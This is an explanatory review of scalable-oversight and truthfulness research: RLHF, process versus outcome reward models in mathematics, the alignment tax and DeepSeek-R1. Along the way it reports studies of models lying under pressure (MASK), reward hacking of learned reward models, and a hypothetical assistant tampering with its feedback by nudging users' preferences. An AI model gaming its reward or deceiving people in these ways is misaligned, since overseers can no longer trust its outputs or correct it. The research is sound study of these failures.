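# Oversight and truthfulness methods that also made AI systems more capable

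## What these methods were meant to do, and how to tell that they raised capability

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to supervise models on tasks that people find hard to judge directly. A related branch, truthfulness research, tries to get language models to say fewer false things. Researchers in both fields wanted AI systems that people could check and trust, and several of their methods also made the models better at their tasks.

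Most of the evidence comes from four methods. In process supervision, people mark each step of a mathematical solution as right or wrong, and a second model learns to do the same. Factored cognition splits a large task, such as summarising a book, into small subtasks that a person can check one at a time. In a third method, a model searches the web and quotes the passages that support its answer. In self-critique, a model points out flaws in its own output, either to help a person judge the output or to revise it. All four methods aim to make outputs legible, meaning that a person can follow them and spot their errors.

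### How developers train a language model

In pretraining, developers train a neural network on a very large body of text, much of it from the web, until it predicts the next word or word fragment well. This alone does not make the network a useful assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from GPT-3, the OpenAI model the researchers started from. When they asked it in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it produced more story prompts. They chose this prompt to illustrate the problem, but the problem was general.

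Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of chosen examples. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the model using people's judgements of its outputs. Ouyang and colleagues did both, with about 40 contractors, and called the result InstructGPT. The contractors first wrote demonstrations of good answers, which the team used to fine-tune GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine outputs. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, which gives each response to a prompt a single score. The reward model is trained so that the difference between two responses' scores approximates the log odds that a contractor would prefer one to the other. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 2 means odds of roughly seven to one.

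In the last stage, the model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the model towards higher-scoring answers. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from the fine-tuned version. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook with a revision dated November 2026, still organises the subject around this sequence.

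A reward model can also be used to choose among answers, with no further training of the model that writes them. This method, called best-of-N, samples N answers to the same question, scores each with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. It appears throughout the literature on these oversight and truthfulness methods.

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that sufficiently large models reasoned better when the prompt included a few worked examples. With eight such examples, Google's PaLM set a record on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. It beat a GPT-3 that was fine-tuned on the task and paired with a verifier, a second model that judges whether an answer is correct.

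### The oversight problem

All the feedback in RLHF comes from human judgement. Where contractors cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, the reward model can only learn which answers look good to them. Even on the fairly ordinary requests in the InstructGPT data, contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. The team also generally told them to skip tasks they lacked the expertise to judge, which is sensible for a first product but removes the hardest material from the training signal.

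*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) defines scalable oversight as the ability to supervise models reliably in a way that keeps working once they reach and pass broadly human-level performance. The paper also describes how to study this before such models exist. Researchers pick a task on which the model knows more than ordinary participants but less than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts only grade the outcome at the end. This design is called sandwiching because the model's knowledge falls between that of the two groups.

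In their trial, participants chatted with an unreliable assistant while they answered exam questions, or questions about a long story they had no time to read. The team used the correct test answers in place of experts. Participants working with the model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone, and up to 36 points higher than unaided participants. The trial was small, with 100 questions and results from four people per task, after the team excluded one unusually strong participant from each.

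Bowman and colleagues distinguish capability from alignment in a way that matters for what follows. They call a model capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as fine-tuning or a few examples in the prompt, makes it perform well. They call it misaligned if it has that capability but still performs poorly when simply asked to do the task. Fixing this kind of misalignment will raise scores, although the model may have learned little that is new. They write that oversight techniques aim to improve "a model's capability and, especially, its alignment". Better performance is therefore an expected result of this research, though the size of the gain or the method that produced it may still be surprising.

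It is not yet known whether oversight methods will work where safety researchers most need them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes the same basic plan, in which people check easy subtasks and use those judgements to assess the main task. The paper says it is unclear whether such proposals work for research tasks without a clear criterion of success.

### Truthfulness, honesty and accuracy

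Everyday speech and many benchmarks conflate truthfulness, honesty and having only true beliefs. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes them by comparing what a system states, what it believes and what is true. A system is truthful if everything it states is true, honest if it states only what it believes, and "undeluded" if everything it believes is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, but an honest system with false beliefs may state falsehoods.

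Evans's *Truthful and honest AI*, a call for research proposals, uses the shape of the Earth to illustrate the difference between truthfulness and honesty. A system that believes the Earth is flat is honest if it says so. Another system might hold the same belief but answer "round" because that scores better on science quizzes, which makes it truthful on this point but not honest.

Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness to honesty as a standard for two reasons. First, checking truthfulness requires no theory of what a machine believes. Second, a system that sincerely believes falsehoods would satisfy a rule that demanded only honesty, and training may favour such a system if false statements bring rewards. Ouyang and colleagues could not determine what their model believed, so they too chose truthfulness and measured how often its statements were true.

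Accuracy is a property of a model's beliefs, or in practice of the answers it gives when nothing pushes it to say otherwise. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy and honesty separately. The benchmark first puts a model under pressure to say something false about a factual matter, for instance by having it draft a press statement. It then asks neutral questions on the same matter to establish the model's belief, and checks whether the statement contradicts that belief. Across 27 models, those with more training compute were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). The scores are dated because they come from models available in early 2025, but the separation between accuracy and honesty is a lasting result.

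A system can also be truthful without being useful, because it says nothing false when it declines to answer. In the InstructGPT experiments, the team instructed its models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain. The largest model fine-tuned only on demonstrations then gave true answers to 85% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, but only 21% of its answers were both true and informative.

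This makes a truthfulness score hard to interpret. A method can raise the score by teaching the model more facts, by making it abstain more often, or by stopping it from repeating claims it has the information to reject. Adding knowledge clearly improves capability, but more abstention does not. Ren and colleagues call presenting improved capability as evidence of safer behaviour "safetywashing", and they give inferring greater honesty from higher factual accuracy as an example.

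### The alignment tax and its negative form

Safety work had a reputation for reducing performance. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax in the usual way, as the model's score on a general evaluation before safety training minus its score afterwards. The tax is therefore negative if the score goes up.

InstructGPT is the standard historical example. People preferred the largest version's outputs to GPT-3's in 85% of direct comparisons, but RLHF made the model worse on several public benchmarks. The team then changed the last stage of training so that the model kept training on next-word prediction with ordinary pretraining text while it learned from the reward model. The figures below are for the largest model, with a few solved examples in each prompt where the benchmark allows it.

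| Benchmark | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning over paragraphs) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from a passage?) | 61.4 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

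Ouyang and colleagues called the losses an alignment tax and said their remedy, mixing in pretraining text, removed most of it. That is fair for the results in this table. But on RTE, a small test of 277 questions, RLHF raised the score even before the remedy was applied. The size of the tax also depends on the prompt. On DROP, the remedy recovered about three quarters of the loss when the prompt included solved examples. Without them, the score had fallen from 27.5 to 13.1 and recovered only to 15.2.

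The remedy was also fairly specific. On a small version of the model, the team instead strengthened the penalty for drift to as much as a hundred times its normal value, but the losses remained.

Ouyang and colleagues cared about the alignment tax because developers may avoid a method that lowers performance, which would leave the most capable systems unaligned. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a blog post, adds two other taxes, the effort of alignment work and the delay before release. It also suggests measuring lost performance in a more commercial way, by the extra computing a safer model needs at answer time to match the old score. If the model always has to write two answers and keep the better one to do that, the tax is 100%.

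By 2023 some researchers were reporting negative alignment taxes, meaning that a safety method had improved capability. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) made that claim for mathematics, and *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that the large tax once expected now looks increasingly unlikely. Such claims depend on the baseline. The InstructGPT figures compare a model with itself before safety training, whereas the mathematics result compares two ways of giving feedback, both of which involve extra training. The mathematics comparison can show that the safer method works better than the other, but not how either affects capability relative to no extra training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, finds that studies of the tax measure different aspects of the trade-off, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together rather than assuming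 a loss.

### What counts as serving both ends

A claim that some method served safety and capability at once needs three things to support it.

A safety motive should be on record from the time of the work, because almost any improvement can be given a safety rationale afterwards. Chain-of-thought prompting, for example, produces reasoning that people can read, which safety researchers later emphasised, but Wei and colleagues introduced it as a way to get better answers. Evans's call for proposals, by contrast, explains how truthful models might help with alignment. If a model accurately reports the consequences of its actions, trainers can use its reports to reward or penalise actions that they could not evaluate alone. The call asks for methods that keep good performance on other benchmarks, so the hope was to lose almost no capability.

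The method must also raise some measure of task performance other than a safety score, such as the share of problems solved. Whether RLHF meets this requirement depends on the measure. Contractors strongly preferred the outputs of models trained with it, while some benchmark scores rose and others fell.

The comparison also has to hold the model and the amount of computing fixed. The most quoted InstructGPT result is that people preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The difference in size works against the method, so it doesn't exaggerate the gain. A cleaner test in the same paper started from the same 175-billion-parameter model each time and changed the training data. People preferred InstructGPT to versions fine-tuned on two large collections of public language tasks in 78% and 79% of comparisons, though the amount of training still differed.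 Few studies meet this condition perfectly, so it is useful to ask how much of the gain a mismatch could explain.

Gains that survive can be of different kinds. A method may improve the generator, the model that writes the answers, so that a single attempt is more likely to succeed. It may improve selection, so that the same set of attempts yields a better final choice. Or it may simply use more computation on each answer, through longer reasoning, more attempts or extra rounds of revision.

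Better selection can greatly raise the success rate even when the generator stays the same. Suppose a generator solves a certain problem one time in five, and its attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of ten attempts is right is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A perfect judge choosing among the ten would therefore succeed about 89% of the time, while someone picking at random would succeed 20% of the time. Both use the same generator and the same compute to write the attempts, so the whole difference comes from selection. But when best-of-10 with a good reward model beats a single attempt, the comparison combines the effect of better selection with that of generating ten times as many attempts. A fair comparison would be with another way of using ten attempts.

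Developers can also use a reward model to improve the generator itself, either by training it on the answers the reward model selects or by using the scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. This can fail, because a generator under training may find answers that score well without being right. A best-of-N result is therefore evidence about the reward model, and testing whether the generator would improve when trained with it takes a separate experiment.

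## Rewarding each step of a mathematical solution

The best-known claim of a negative alignment tax comes from mathematics. Most math problems have one right answer, which a program can check, and a person can check each step of the working. Researchers could therefore train one reward model on final answers and another on steps, and see which evaluated solutions better.

### Two ways to score a solution

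Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result. To train an outcome reward model, researchers sample many solutions to problems with known answers, and a program marks each solution right or wrong based on its last line. The reward model learns to predict that mark from the solution's text. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had their model predict the mark after every word fragment and used the last prediction as the score for the whole solution.

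Process supervision is feedback on each step of the reasoning. No simple program could supply it, so Lightman and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, had people read solutions line by line. A process reward model learns from such labels to estimate, at the end of each line, the probability that the line is correct. Comparing whole solutions takes a single number, and Lightman and colleagues used the product of the step probabilities:

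score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If each p is the chance that a step is right given that the earlier ones are, the product is the chance that the whole solution has no mistakes. The product slightly favours short solutions, because four steps at 0.98 each give 0.92 and twenty give 0.67. Using the lowest step probability instead changed the team's main result by less than one percentage point.

The problem on the labelling screen is to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. If the numerator is x, then x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. The answer is 14, since 14/35 = 2/5. The table shows a correct solution beside an invented one with two mistakes.

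| Step | Correct solution | Flawed solution | Verdict on the flawed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5x = 2(3x − 7) | 5x = 2(3x − 7) | right |
| 2 | 5x = 6x − 14 | 5x = 6x + 14 | wrong: 2 × (−7) is −14 |
| 3 | −x = −14 | −x = 14 | follows from step 2 |
| 4 | x = 14 | x = 14 | wrong: −x = 14 gives x = −14 |

Both solutions end in 14, so the answer-checking program marks both as right, and an outcome reward model trained on them learns to score the flawed working as highly as the sound working. A careful reader would mark step 2 of the flawed solution as wrong. If a process reward model gives that step a 0.05 probability of being correct and every other step 0.98, the flawed solution scores about 0.05 and the correct one 0.92.

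In most of the data, Lightman and colleagues' labellers stopped at the first wrong step so that step labels could be compared fairly with feedback on the final answer. When a solution is wrong, both kinds of feedback show that it contains a mistake, and step labels add only the location of the first one. Solutions whose errors cancel out are an exception, because the final answer is marked correct even though a step is marked wrong.

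### Grade-school problems: similar answers, better reasoning

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task. The team was partly motivated by safety. They thought that reasoning people can follow might help expose systems that reach good-looking results by deceptive means. They also worried about tampering, where a system corrupts the feedback it receives. In their example, an assistant rewarded for users' total satisfaction over many conversations might nudge users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action on its own merits, a later change in users' preferences doesn't alter the reward for that action, so training gives the assistant no incentive to nudge them.

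Arithmetic problems can show whether feedback on each step hurts performance, although they can't test that argument. The team used a model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and reasoning error, the share of correctly answered problems whose working contains at least one mistake. They estimated reasoning error by having people check 200 correctly answered solutions per model.

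The purest outcome method started from a model with five worked examples in its prompt. The researchers sampled 96 solutions per problem, kept those with the right answer, fine-tuned the model on them and repeated the cycle. The simplest process method fine-tuned the model to imitate the written solutions that come with GSM8K. For other runs, people marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 model solutions, and the researchers trained a process reward model on these labels. At test time, every system generated 96 solutions and chose an answer by majority vote or by a vote weighted by each solution's reward model score.

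| Training of the generator | Choice among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
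| Imitation, then training on outcome reward model scores | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then training on process reward model scores | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Comparable systems had similar rates of final-answer error but differed more in their rates of reasoning error. One problem asked how many face masks a man uses in two days. The model trained on final answers wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the correct answer of 12. The reasoning error rates are noisy, though. The 19.8% rate would be 7.9% if a mistake counted only when both raters saw it, and 31.7% if one rater were enough.

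The outcome reward model was trained only on whether final answers were correct, yet its step-by-step predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally to check it. When they trained the generator on this reward model's scores rather than directly on correct answers, reasoning error fell from 12.4% to 5.5% without training on any step labels. They warned that these results may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom leads to a right answer.

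Sound reasoning also helped the system choose which problems to decline. When the generator trained to imitate written solutions could decline the 30% of problems on which its best solution scored lowest, its final-answer error fell about fivefold, from 14.1% to 2.7%. The error of the generator trained on final answers fell only threefold.

Later accounts differ on which method needed fewer labels. In the original paper, outcome supervision needed fewer. Training on final answers takes one to four word fragments of labelled text per question, while imitation takes a written solution hundreds of fragments long. Lightman and colleagues describe the opposite result, writing that process supervision "achieved those results with less data". They may have meant the reward models, since the process reward model learned from 1,560 labelled solutions and the outcome reward model from 96 samples for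 each of about 7,100 training problems. But Uesato and colleagues built the process reward model by continuing to train the outcome reward model, so it benefited from all those samples too. A program had labelled those samples at almost no cost, whereas people had to label the steps.

### Harder problems and far more labels

Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison six months later with a stronger model, GPT-4 base, much more human feedback and harder problems. The problems came from MATH, a dataset of competition-style questions. They first fine-tuned the generator to write one step per line, which was meant to teach it a format and no new skill, and then did not train it further.

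The labellers marked each line positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were technically valid but misleading or a poor idea. They could see the correct final answer but not a worked solution, so that they wouldn't favour one way of reaching it. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The team got that many problems by moving 4,500 from the official test set into the training set, and tested on the remaining 500.

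They also chose which solutions people should read. Labelling solutions with obvious blunders does little to improve the reward model, so they looked for solutions with wrong answers that the current process reward model rated highly. The model must have misjudged at least one step in each. They retrained it after every round of labelling and used the new version to pick the next batch.

For the main test, the generator wrote 1,860 solutions to each problem. The process reward model chose a correct solution on 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model and 69.6% for majority voting. Its lead grew with the number of solutions and held on both easy and hard problems. On the easiest fifth of problems, the outcome reward model got slightly worse with more samples, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the model scores above the correct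 ones.

The process reward model picked out a correct simplification of tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, even though the generator solved that problem in only 0.1% of attempts, or about twice in 1,860. But it also accepted a wrong answer to a probability problem. In that problem, Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, Bob moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The generator's solution didn't account for Bob having two balls of the same colour, either of which he could return, so it gave 1/6 instead of 1/3.

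The two reward models had trained on different data, which makes the 5.8-point gap hard to interpret. The outcome reward model had about ten times as many solutions, but they were a random sample, while the process reward model had the hard cases that the team had selected. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a cleaner comparison with smaller models, which had used roughly 200 times less computing in pretraining. The large process reward model took the place of the human labellers. Three sets of small reward models trained on identical solutions and differed only in their labels:

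- step labels from the large model, up to the first error
- one label per solution from the large model, "right" only if it accepted every step
- one label per solution from checking the final answer

Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem, followed by whole-solution labels from the large model and then final-answer checks. The large model's whole-solution labels did better than answer checks because they identify solutions that reach the right answer through wrong working, like the flawed solution above. Step labels from the same model did better still because they also show where the first mistake is.

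Lightman and colleagues call this second effect credit assignment. When a solution fails, the label used to train an outcome reward model doesn't identify the wrong step, so the model has to infer it. On hard problems, such a label carries little information. If the generator succeeds in 5% of attempts, learning that one attempt failed provides only about 0.07 bits, because failure was almost certain. If the attempt has ten steps and the first error is equally likely to be in any of them, learning its position adds about 3.3 bits.

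They also tested the large reward models on exams that appeared after the generator's pretraining data had been collected, with 100 solutions per question.

| Exam | Questions | Process reward model | Outcome reward model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
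| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The process reward model scored highest on every exam, including two outside mathematics. The outcome reward model did worse than majority voting on three of the four exams, so part of the 9-point gap between the two models comes from the outcome model's poor performance on unfamiliar questions.

In the small-model experiments, the team estimated that labelling mostly convincing wrong solutions was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling random ones. Finding the wrong solutions required checking final answers, so even the leading example of process supervision relied on outcome checks. The team also tried to keep retraining the model that selected solutions, but this made training unstable, and they never found out why.

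The amount of labelling may also explain why Uesato and colleagues saw so little difference in final answers. In the small-scale results, a little process supervision performs about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and process supervision performs better when both have plenty of data.

### Was the alignment tax negative?

Lightman and colleagues conclude that process supervision has a negative alignment tax. They make a good case on performance. Both reward models chose from the same pool of solutions, so extra attempts cannot explain the gap in their results, and the small-scale runs rule out a difference in training data as the cause.

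The evidence for the alignment side of the claim is much weaker. All of the gain came from using the reward model to select among solutions the generator had already produced. The team wrote that they deliberately did not use it to train the generator. OpenAI's announcement nevertheless said that process supervision "directly trains the model to produce a chain-of-thought" that people endorse. This is a possible use of the method, but the experiment did not include it.

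The team did not measure any safety property either. They graded the selected solutions only by final answer, so they did not report how often those solutions contained false steps or how easily readers could follow them. Uesato and colleagues did measure reasoning errors and found that process supervision reduced them, but it improved final answers little. The evidence for safer reasoning and the evidence for better performance therefore come from different experiments, which used different models and problems.

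If the alignment tax includes the effort of alignment work, as some researchers count it, then 800,000 human labels are a considerable tax compared with checking only the answer, which needs no human labels.

In a small experiment, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026, *Reward Granularity in RLVR*) trained a half-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with step rewards and then examined its reasoning. A program assigned the rewards by comparing each calculation with those in the reference solution. The model answered 63.7% of the test questions correctly, against 53.8% for the same model trained on final answers. But on 45 questions where they also assessed the working, only 22% of its solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40% after final-answer training and 56% before either kind of training. It had learned to write too many steps, some of which were inconsistent with one another. The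 drop in well-formed solutions contradicts the abstract's claim that step rewards led to more valid reasoning. With a reward weighted 90% on steps and 10% on the final answer, accuracy was 61.1% and 60% of solutions were well formed.

The sample was only 45 questions, and the model was tiny. Still, this is the kind of test needed to evaluate the alignment claim, and it shows that rewarding each step can raise accuracy while making the reasoning harder to trust.

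### Step labels without people

Researchers soon looked for ways to avoid the cost of human labels. Two projects from 2024, Math-Shepherd and MiPS, used a model to label the steps. The model completes a partly finished solution several times, and a program checks how many completions reach the known answer. That share becomes the label for the steps so far, so two right answers out of eight give a label of 0.25. Math-Shepherd instead labels the steps "correct" if the share is above zero.

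Testing every step this way takes a lot of computation. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduces it with a binary search. The search begins at the midpoint of a wrong solution. If some completions from there reach the right answer, the first error must come later, and if none do, it probably came earlier. The search then halves the remaining stretch and repeats. With eight completions at each point, a 16-step solution needs about 32 completions instead of 128. The method also stores the completions in a tree so that later searches can reuse them.

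This gave the team, most of them at Google DeepMind, 1.5 million step labels with no human annotation. Their process reward model raised the accuracy of an instruction-tuned Gemini Pro from 51% to 69.4% on the 500 MATH problems that Lightman and colleagues had set aside. The team combined the reward model with a weighted vote over many solutions, so the gain came from both better selection and extra attempts.

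Automatic labels also change what a process reward model learns. A positive human label means that someone read the step and accepted it, whereas a positive automatic label means only that the model could still reach the right answer afterwards. A false step can pass this test if the model later recovers or makes a second error that cancels the first. The safety argument for process supervision relied on human endorsement, which automatic labels don't provide.

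Reward models trained on human labels have also been better at finding mistakes than those trained on automatic labels. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution, or recognise that there isn't one. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for two reward models built on the same 7-billion-parameter model. The one trained on PRM800K's human labels scored 56.5 out of 100, and the one trained on Math-Shepherd's automatic labels scored 28.9. On the hardest set of problems, the scores were 44.3 and 7.7.

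### DeepSeek-R1 and the return of final-answer rewards

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how far a model could get without step rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from its DeepSeek-V3 base model by reinforcement learning, without first fine-tuning it on human demonstrations. The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. A program checked whether the final answer was right, or whether computer code passed its tests, and the model had to put its reasoning between set markers.

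For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and training compared them with one another:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and right answers earn 1 point, each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes every word fragment in the right answers more likely and every one in the wrong answers less likely, regardless of whether the step it belongs to was good or bad.

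Training on this crude signal alone raised R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote over its answers raised it to 86.7%. Its reasoning grew longer, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches, although DeepSeek had not rewarded these habits directly. The text was hard to read and mixed languages, so for the released model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance. Guo, Yang and colleagues published the work in *Nature* in September 2025 as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

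DeepSeek rejected learned reward models, both outcome and process, for reasoning tasks, mainly because of reward hacking, in which the model under training finds outputs that score well without being right. Retraining the reward model to keep up would have taken a lot of computing and complicated training. *DeepSeek-R1* also described a failed early attempt with process reward models. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the team found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. They also concluded that a model-based step reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking".

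None of this contradicts Lightman and colleagues' results, because the two teams used feedback for different purposes. Lightman and colleagues compared two learned reward models that had to choose among solutions without access to the correct answer. R1-Zero's reward came from a program that had the correct answer, which is much harder to fool. A generator in training can also exploit a reward model's weaknesses more easily than a fixed generator can, because it can adapt to them over thousands of updates.

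*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) later observed this in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on the product of its process reward model scores with no answer check. The model's accuracy was 14.2% on MATH and 31.2% on GSM8K, against 39.8% and 71.1% for the same model trained on final answers. On a set of hard problems, solutions from training of this kind scored an average of 0.51 under the reward model used in training, but 0.03 under a different process reward model. A model with 7 billion parameters lost less than one percentage point on MATH and GSM8K.

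R1 shows that a model can learn strong mathematical reasoning without step rewards when a program can check the answers. Step rewards might still have worked with a better reward model or a more careful design.

### Are outcomes harder to learn from in principle?

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) found mathematically that a learner who sees only outcomes needs less extra data than the credit-assignment argument suggests. They treat a solution as a series of H steps, each of which earns some reward, and assume that the learner sees only the total. Their learner takes a set of candidate rules for rewarding steps and picks the one whose totals best fit the observed totals. It then uses that rule as if it had been given step rewards from the start.

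The main theorem limits how far this can go wrong. When the learner uses the fitted rule to estimate how well some policy (a way of choosing steps) would perform, the error is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √( C × log(K/δ) / N )

N is the number of solutions with outcome labels, K is the number of candidate rules, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. C measures how well the data cover the new policy. It is the largest factor by which the new policy visits any situation and takes any particular step there more often than the policy that produced the data. Surprisingly, C concerns single steps. A more obvious argument would use the ratio of the probabilities of whole solutions, which can be exponentially larger. Learning from step rewards also depends on C, so outcome data are no harder to learn from than step rewards, up to factors that grow as a power of H.

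Those factors may be large in practice. To keep the error limit constant, N has to grow with the cube of H, so doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many solutions. The improvement from considering single steps instead of whole solutions also depends on many solutions passing through the same situation. For a language model, the situation is usually defined as the entire text so far, and only one path leads to any given text, so C is as large as the ratio for whole solutions. Outcome and step feedback remain comparable, but the guarantee is weak for both.

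The theorem also assumes that the outcome is the sum of the true step rewards. A teacher's marks for each step don't always add up this way. The flawed solution to x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 gets full marks for its outcome despite two wrong steps. Rewards fitted to explain outcomes may therefore differ from a person's judgment of a step. So the theorem weakens the case for step labels based on performance more than the case based on legibility.

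Jia and colleagues also prove that a step's advantage, meaning how much it changes the expected outcome, works as an ideal step reward. Suppose the chance of success is 90% before a step and 80% after it. The step's advantage is −10 points, but an automatic label that records the 80% makes it look like a good step. They show that rewarding this raw value can lead to worse results. They conclude that any gap between outcome and process supervision in practice probably comes from the learning algorithms, not from a lack of information in the data.

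### Getting step judgements from outcomes, and using both

Fan and colleagues took this idea further in September 2026 by training a model to judge steps using only outcome labels. The model reasons about a solution in writing, labels each step as valid or invalid, and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. It earns a reward only if the verdict is right. Because checking the steps helps the model reach the right verdict, training also improves the step labels, even though nobody grades them.

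A model with 4 billion parameters scored 60.3 on ProcessBench before training and 85.2 after training on 3,200 outcome-labelled solutions. The older reward model trained on PRM800K scored 56.5. The improvement depended on written reasoning. The same kind of training improved the step labels by 13.9 points when the model wrote out its reasoning, but by only 0.7 points when it output labels alone.

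Getting better at finding errors made the judge only slightly more accurate at choosing answers. When it picked one of eight solutions to each problem, it was right 73.3% of the time on average across five benchmarks, compared with 67.8% for majority voting and 78.1% for a perfect judge. But the same model reached 72.8% with no extra training when researchers simply asked it to judge. Recent reasoning models seem to have learned most of this skill from other training.

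The method relies on a close link between the steps and the outcome. If a judge can guess the verdict by a shortcut, it doesn't need to examine the steps as closely. Fan and colleagues saw this with an older model, whose verdicts kept improving while its step labels got worse.

Agrawal and colleagues combine the two signals differently. They start from a weakness in the training method behind R1-Zero. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward. When a model solves a problem 5% of the time, there is about a 44% chance (0.95¹⁶) that 16 attempts will all fail. In the researchers' tests, the 1.5-billion-parameter model found no correct answer to 45.6% of MATH problems at the start of training, and to 82.9% of problems in a harder collection.

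VeriGate uses the answer check when a group contains both right and wrong answers, and uses a process reward model only when every answer is wrong. It credits each step with the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps, then compares that sum with the average for the same problem. A model therefore gains nothing from a stylistic trick that raises every score equally.

The authors report average relative gains of about 20% for their small model and 12% for their large one over training on final answers alone, but the larger figure largely reflects one small benchmark. In absolute terms, average accuracy on the six benchmarks rose by about 3.0 points for the small model and 1.6 for the large one. An improved form of final-answer training, which used no step rewards, closed more than half of the small model's gap. The more convincing result is that step scores, though useful as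 a fallback, were harmful as the only guide. Removing the answer check from VeriGate cut the small model's accuracy on MATH problems from 41.6% to 34.0%.

### Where step rewards still make sense

For training on problems with a reliable answer key, final-answer rewards now have a better record than step rewards. They require almost no resources, resist reward hacking and don't depend on a definition of a step. Step rewards are still useful on problems that the model always gets wrong, where it can't learn from final-answer rewards, and possibly in very small models, as Palandye and colleagues found.

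When a system is in use, there is no answer key, so something has to judge the finished answers and choose among them. Lightman and colleagues found their gain on this task. A separately trained process reward model is less necessary for it than in 2023, since a capable model can now inspect the steps itself, but good judging still depends on checking each step.

A correct final answer isn't always enough. A student also needs correct working. A mathematical proof has no final number to compare with an answer key, which is one reason DeepSeek later built DeepSeekMath-V2 around judging whole proofs. Uesato and colleagues suggest using outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere.

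Much valuable work lies outside mathematics and code, but *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) finds that progress from automatic rewards has been hard to extend there because open-ended tasks lack reliable rewards. DeepSeek also could not find a reliable reward for tasks such as writing, so it relied on human-written examples and kept reinforcement learning short, because longer training against a learned reward model risked reward hacking.

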